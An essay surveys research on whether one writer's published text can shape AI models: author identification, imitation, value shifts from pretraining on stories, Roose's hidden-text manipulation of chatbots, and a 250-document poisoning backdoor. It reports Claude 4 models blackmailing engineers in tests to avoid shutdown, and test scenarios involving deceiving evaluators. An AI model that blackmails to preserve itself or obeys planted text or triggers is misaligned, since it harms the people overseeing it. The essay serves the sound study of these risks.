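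To make a model useful day to day, RobertM suggests writing down the relevant knowledge and giving it to an already trained model, or recording everything you do at your computer so that a model can search it. Gwern already does the first with his *Manual of Style*, so the two agree more on this point than the title implies.

A commenter defended Gwern by saying that he seemed to have meant passing on values, not literal survival, but Gwern had told Patel that he meant both. The commenter argued more convincingly that having children or getting your name on a statue would also have a tiny effect on the far future, because one person has little influence, and that people want those things anyway.

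## Can one person's published writing change an AI model?

If a writer has published ten million tokens, roughly seven and a half million words, and a developer trains a model on thirty trillion, the writer supplies one token in every three million. The writer's text then accounts for about a three-millionth of the changes that pretraining makes to the model's parameters. Both figures are round assumptions. With the same training set, a website of two million tokens would supply one token in fifteen million.

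A writer's share of the whole training corpus doesn't determine how much the model changes. If the corpus contains only two million tokens about a rare goat disease, and one writer produced half of them, much of the model's information about the disease will come from that writer.

Developers also choose what to train on. Gwern pointed out in a 2026 comment that Twitter works hard to block the programs that collect text, so most models learn little from people who mainly tweet. He thinks this is true even of Grok, which belongs to the same company. But if a developer considers a writer's text unusually good and trains on it five times, its share of the training data grows almost exactly fivefold.

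The answer also depends on the kind of change. A model can retain information about what someone wrote, recognize or imitate them, or develop values closer to theirs. Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others.

### What a model knows about a person

Gwern cited the journalist Kevin Roose as a warning to careless writers. In February 2023, Roose published a long, strange conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. The story went viral and, according to Longreads, many other publications covered it. When Roose later asked chatbots about himself, some of the answers were openly hostile.

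In *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?*, published in The New York Times on 30 August 2024, Kevin Roose described trying to improve what chatbots said about him. He theorized that the systems had trained on news coverage of him and learned to associate his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot. Experts advised him to put favourable information about himself on sites that AI systems often use as sources. He also added text to his website that human visitors couldn't see, and The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* treated the result as proof that chatbots are easy to manipulate. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Roose that a text a model memorizes is "memorialized in the language model".

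Roose's theory is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a comparison model without the Sydney articles. The case also mixes two mechanisms. An association learned in training stays until the company retrains or replaces the model, but a chatbot that searches the web can change its answer as soon as a page changes. The hidden text probably worked through web search. The models had also seen a news story that many people retold with Roose as a character, not just his own writing. Companies have since replaced the models he tested, so his experience is little evidence of how chatbots treat him now.

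In another 2026 comment, Gwern discussed names that models connect only with a project, and explained that "you also have to write about yourself." If someone translates many essays but writes nothing about themselves, a model can learn about the people who wrote the essays but not about the translator.

### Recognizing a writer

Truesight has become much easier to demonstrate since 2024, when Gwern reported that models could identify his unsigned comments. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from unpublished drafts, her high school writing, and work in genres she had never published in. One sample, part of a political column, was 125 words long, according to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026). A friend repeated the test on a different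 computer and got the same answer, so the model probably wasn't using Piper's account details.

The columnist Megan McArdle then tested whether Claude could identify her from her unpublished work. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes her as saying that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unfinished science fiction novel, but as few as 124 words of her eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed the most specific biographical details.

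Piper and McArdle have both published a lot under their own names. In *Claude knows who you are*, a much less famous blogger reports that the model also identified him, even from his private instructions for Claude with his location and most telling preferences removed. It identified another LessWrong user from a long extract of a post, but not from much shorter ones.

People are more likely to write about startling successes than failures, so the reported failures are useful. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, the researcher Olli Järviniemi gave the model a short message in Finnish. In 23 of 30 attempts, it wrongly named the author as Kaj Sotala, a different Finn who writes on LessWrong. Sotala was a sensible guess given the language and subject, which suggests that some of the model's correct answers may also depend more on what people write about than on how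 they write.

A larger test, *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026), gave models single texts and asked who wrote them. Given only a Reddit comment, Claude Fable 5.2 named the user who wrote it 31% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 named an author for 43% of a set of language processing papers, which it can't have memorized because they all appeared after its release. Papers are easier in one respect, because they usually have several authors and naming any of them counts.

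A detector flagged 770 of 1,559 public peer reviews as AI-generated, and the models could name the reviewer in only 1–4% of those cases. People who hope to leave a trace of themselves in future models are probably better off doing their own writing.

A failed guess doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. Commenters on *Claude doesn't know who you are* reported that a later model did worse than Opus 4.7 on the same samples. One of them suspected that accidents of post-training determine whether a model shows the ability, and that earlier models may have had it without anyone noticing.

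### Imitating a writer

Recognizing an author's writing is much easier than imitating it. Picking one author out of 10,000 takes only about 13 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 10,000), which an odd phrase or two and a telling subject may supply. Writing a convincing new essay in the author's style requires making hundreds of choices that the author would also have made.

Gwern had cited models' imitations of his style in 2024, but by 2026 he was unimpressed by such imitations. When someone suggested that a model could write code indistinguishable from a particular programmer's, Gwern replied that this doesn't work outside code. When OpenAI's Sol or Anthropic's Fable is asked to "write like gwern", it either refuses because he is a living author or produces text that is not much like his. He may have become harder to please, or post-training may have pulled the models towards a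 house style. In his essay *Guardian Angel*, he partly blames post-training and argues that prompting a model whose parameters stay fixed won't produce a useful emulation of one person. If he is right, someone would have to build a good copy deliberately, because publishing a lot would not produce one by itself.

Models also reportedly bring up a character called "Gwern" unprompted. Gwern describes it as a mentor who tends to appear when a conversation turns to the conversation itself, or when a model starts to treat itself as an LLM. Janus, a pseudonymous writer who explores how models behave, traces the character to Gwern's early writing about GPT-3. At the time, Gwern was one of very few people seriously asking what it is like to be an LLM and working out the consequences of seeing tokens instead of letters.

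If Janus is right, this is like the goat disease example. Hardly anyone else had written on the subject, so one writer's share of it was large. But the report comes through Gwern, and it doesn't count how often the character appears or compare it with other names. Gwern's *'AI mode collapse' directory* also lists a 2026 collection of "Gwern Branwen Persona Comments", but a simulation that someone sets up deliberately is much weaker evidence than a character that appears unprompted.

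### Whether a model's values shift

A model can describe a writer's values accurately without acting on them. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), offers one account of how text might affect behaviour. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. Text about how AIs behave would then affect which characters are available, and the paper recommends adding good examples to the training data.

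In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by training four models on text that differed in how it portrayed AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One got ordinary web text, and another got web text with nearly all discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The team then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving evaluators or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the main set of questions.

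| Portrayal of AI in the training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Almost no discussion of AI | 31% | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 27% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 13% |

Before post-training, the model trained on good examples differed from the ordinary one by 36 points. After identical post-training, the gap was 22 points, about three fifths of its original size. The effect of the bad examples didn't last, and the model trained on them ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added the bad examples only towards the end, misalignment after post-training was about 45%.

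Timing mattered for the good examples as well. Adding 500 million tokens of them at the very end of the run gave a final rate of 15%, nearly as good as spreading eleven times as many tokens through the whole run.

So published text about AI can change what a model does, even after post-training. But it would take 550 writers as prolific as the one in the opening estimate to produce 5.5 billion tokens. All the documents also pushed in the same direction, and the team generated thousands to match each question in the main set. The improvement carried over to questions without matching documents, where misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6% before post-training. On tests of general personality, though, post-training removed most of the differences between the models. The models were also small, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading companies use.

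### Five thousand novels about friendly AI

In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron Silverbook announced an attempt to supply good examples through 5,000 AI-written novels that retell familiar plots with a kind, reliable AI among the characters. In one, Huckleberry Finn has an AI companion that doesn't turn evil. Silverbook borrowed the plots because models were bad at knowing when to stop. Chatbots summarized about 2,000 plots from popular public-domain works, and the rest came from a collection of plot summaries. He added three random storytelling tropes to each. His funding page, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, lists a $5,000 contribution towards about a billion tokens of stories.

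Late in training, Tice and colleagues added 5,219 rewritten classics, including a Huckleberry Finn with a steadfast AI companion. They thanked Silverbook for supplying stories, which are almost certainly his novels. The rewritten classics did far less to reduce misaligned choices than the synthetic documents had.

Silverbook's team then produced forty thousand stories, each roughly ten thousand words long, about angelic beings who are unfailingly good to humans. To avoid the bad reputation of fictional AIs, the team trained a model on these stories and then told it that it was one of the angels. The stories beat ordinary web text, but again did not beat the synthetic documents. In *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook called the result mildly positive and said he had become more pessimistic about fiction. Dense, repetitive statements that the angels are always good seemed to work better.

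Novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery, which may partly explain this. The comparison also isn't entirely fair to the novels, because the synthetic documents resembled the test questions much more closely. But the test favored the novels in one way, because the researchers put them straight into the training data, while novels posted on a website would first have to get past a company's filters. The project has since moved on to a contest for better AI fiction. In The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic who had begun reading the entries wrote that they were not slop but not especially good either.

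### What a developer can do with the same amount of text

Training on stories worked better at Anthropic. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in dramatic stories. They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs. Misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A larger set, which added documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning.

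Fourteen million tokens is not much more than the prolific writer's ten million, but these stories had two advantages over the same amount of text on somebody's website. AI models wrote them to Anthropic's specification, and Anthropic trained on them in concentrated form after pretraining, when they weren't mixed in with thirty trillion other tokens.

Anthropic's public explanation went further than the experiments. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company wrote that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments show that good stories help, but not that stories about evil AIs caused the problem. A model could also have learned blackmail from fiction about people.

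### Small amounts of text

The figure that sounds most encouraging for an individual writer, 250 documents, comes from a study of how much harmful text an attacker would have to slip into a training corpus, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

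A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Our prolific writer has published more than twenty times that many tokens.

This doesn't mean that 250 essays could change a model's values. The trigger would rarely appear in other text, so nothing else taught the model a different response to it, and every planted document taught the same simple association. An essay on honesty competes with everything else the model has read about honesty, and the model has to apply its lesson in situations the author never mentioned. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

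In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested a case closer to that of one writer with one cause. They trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as a normal part of competent decisions. On a 26-question test of compassion towards animals, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This comparison favours the documents, because they contained about 5 million tokens of relevant text and the answers contained only 0.2 million. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

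Anthropic's gains may have lasted because the later training in that experiment also rewarded harmless behaviour. If so, a writer's influence on a model's values depends heavily on whether the developer wants the same values, which is close to what Scott Alexander expected.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how strongly a developer's post-training choices affect a model's values. They post-trained models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently, and varied each group's share of the answers in steps of ten percentage points. When one group supplied more of the answers, the models usually sided with it more often than its share of the data would suggest. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on a balanced mix could remove the preference, but another common method, which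 trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left most of it in place.

Liu and colleagues also used the models to train smaller ones. The smaller models picked up the original models' political and other leanings even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. This gives some support to Gwern's idea that leanings can pass from one model to the next. But researchers had deliberately given the original models strong leanings, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the much fainter effect of one person's web pages would carry over too.
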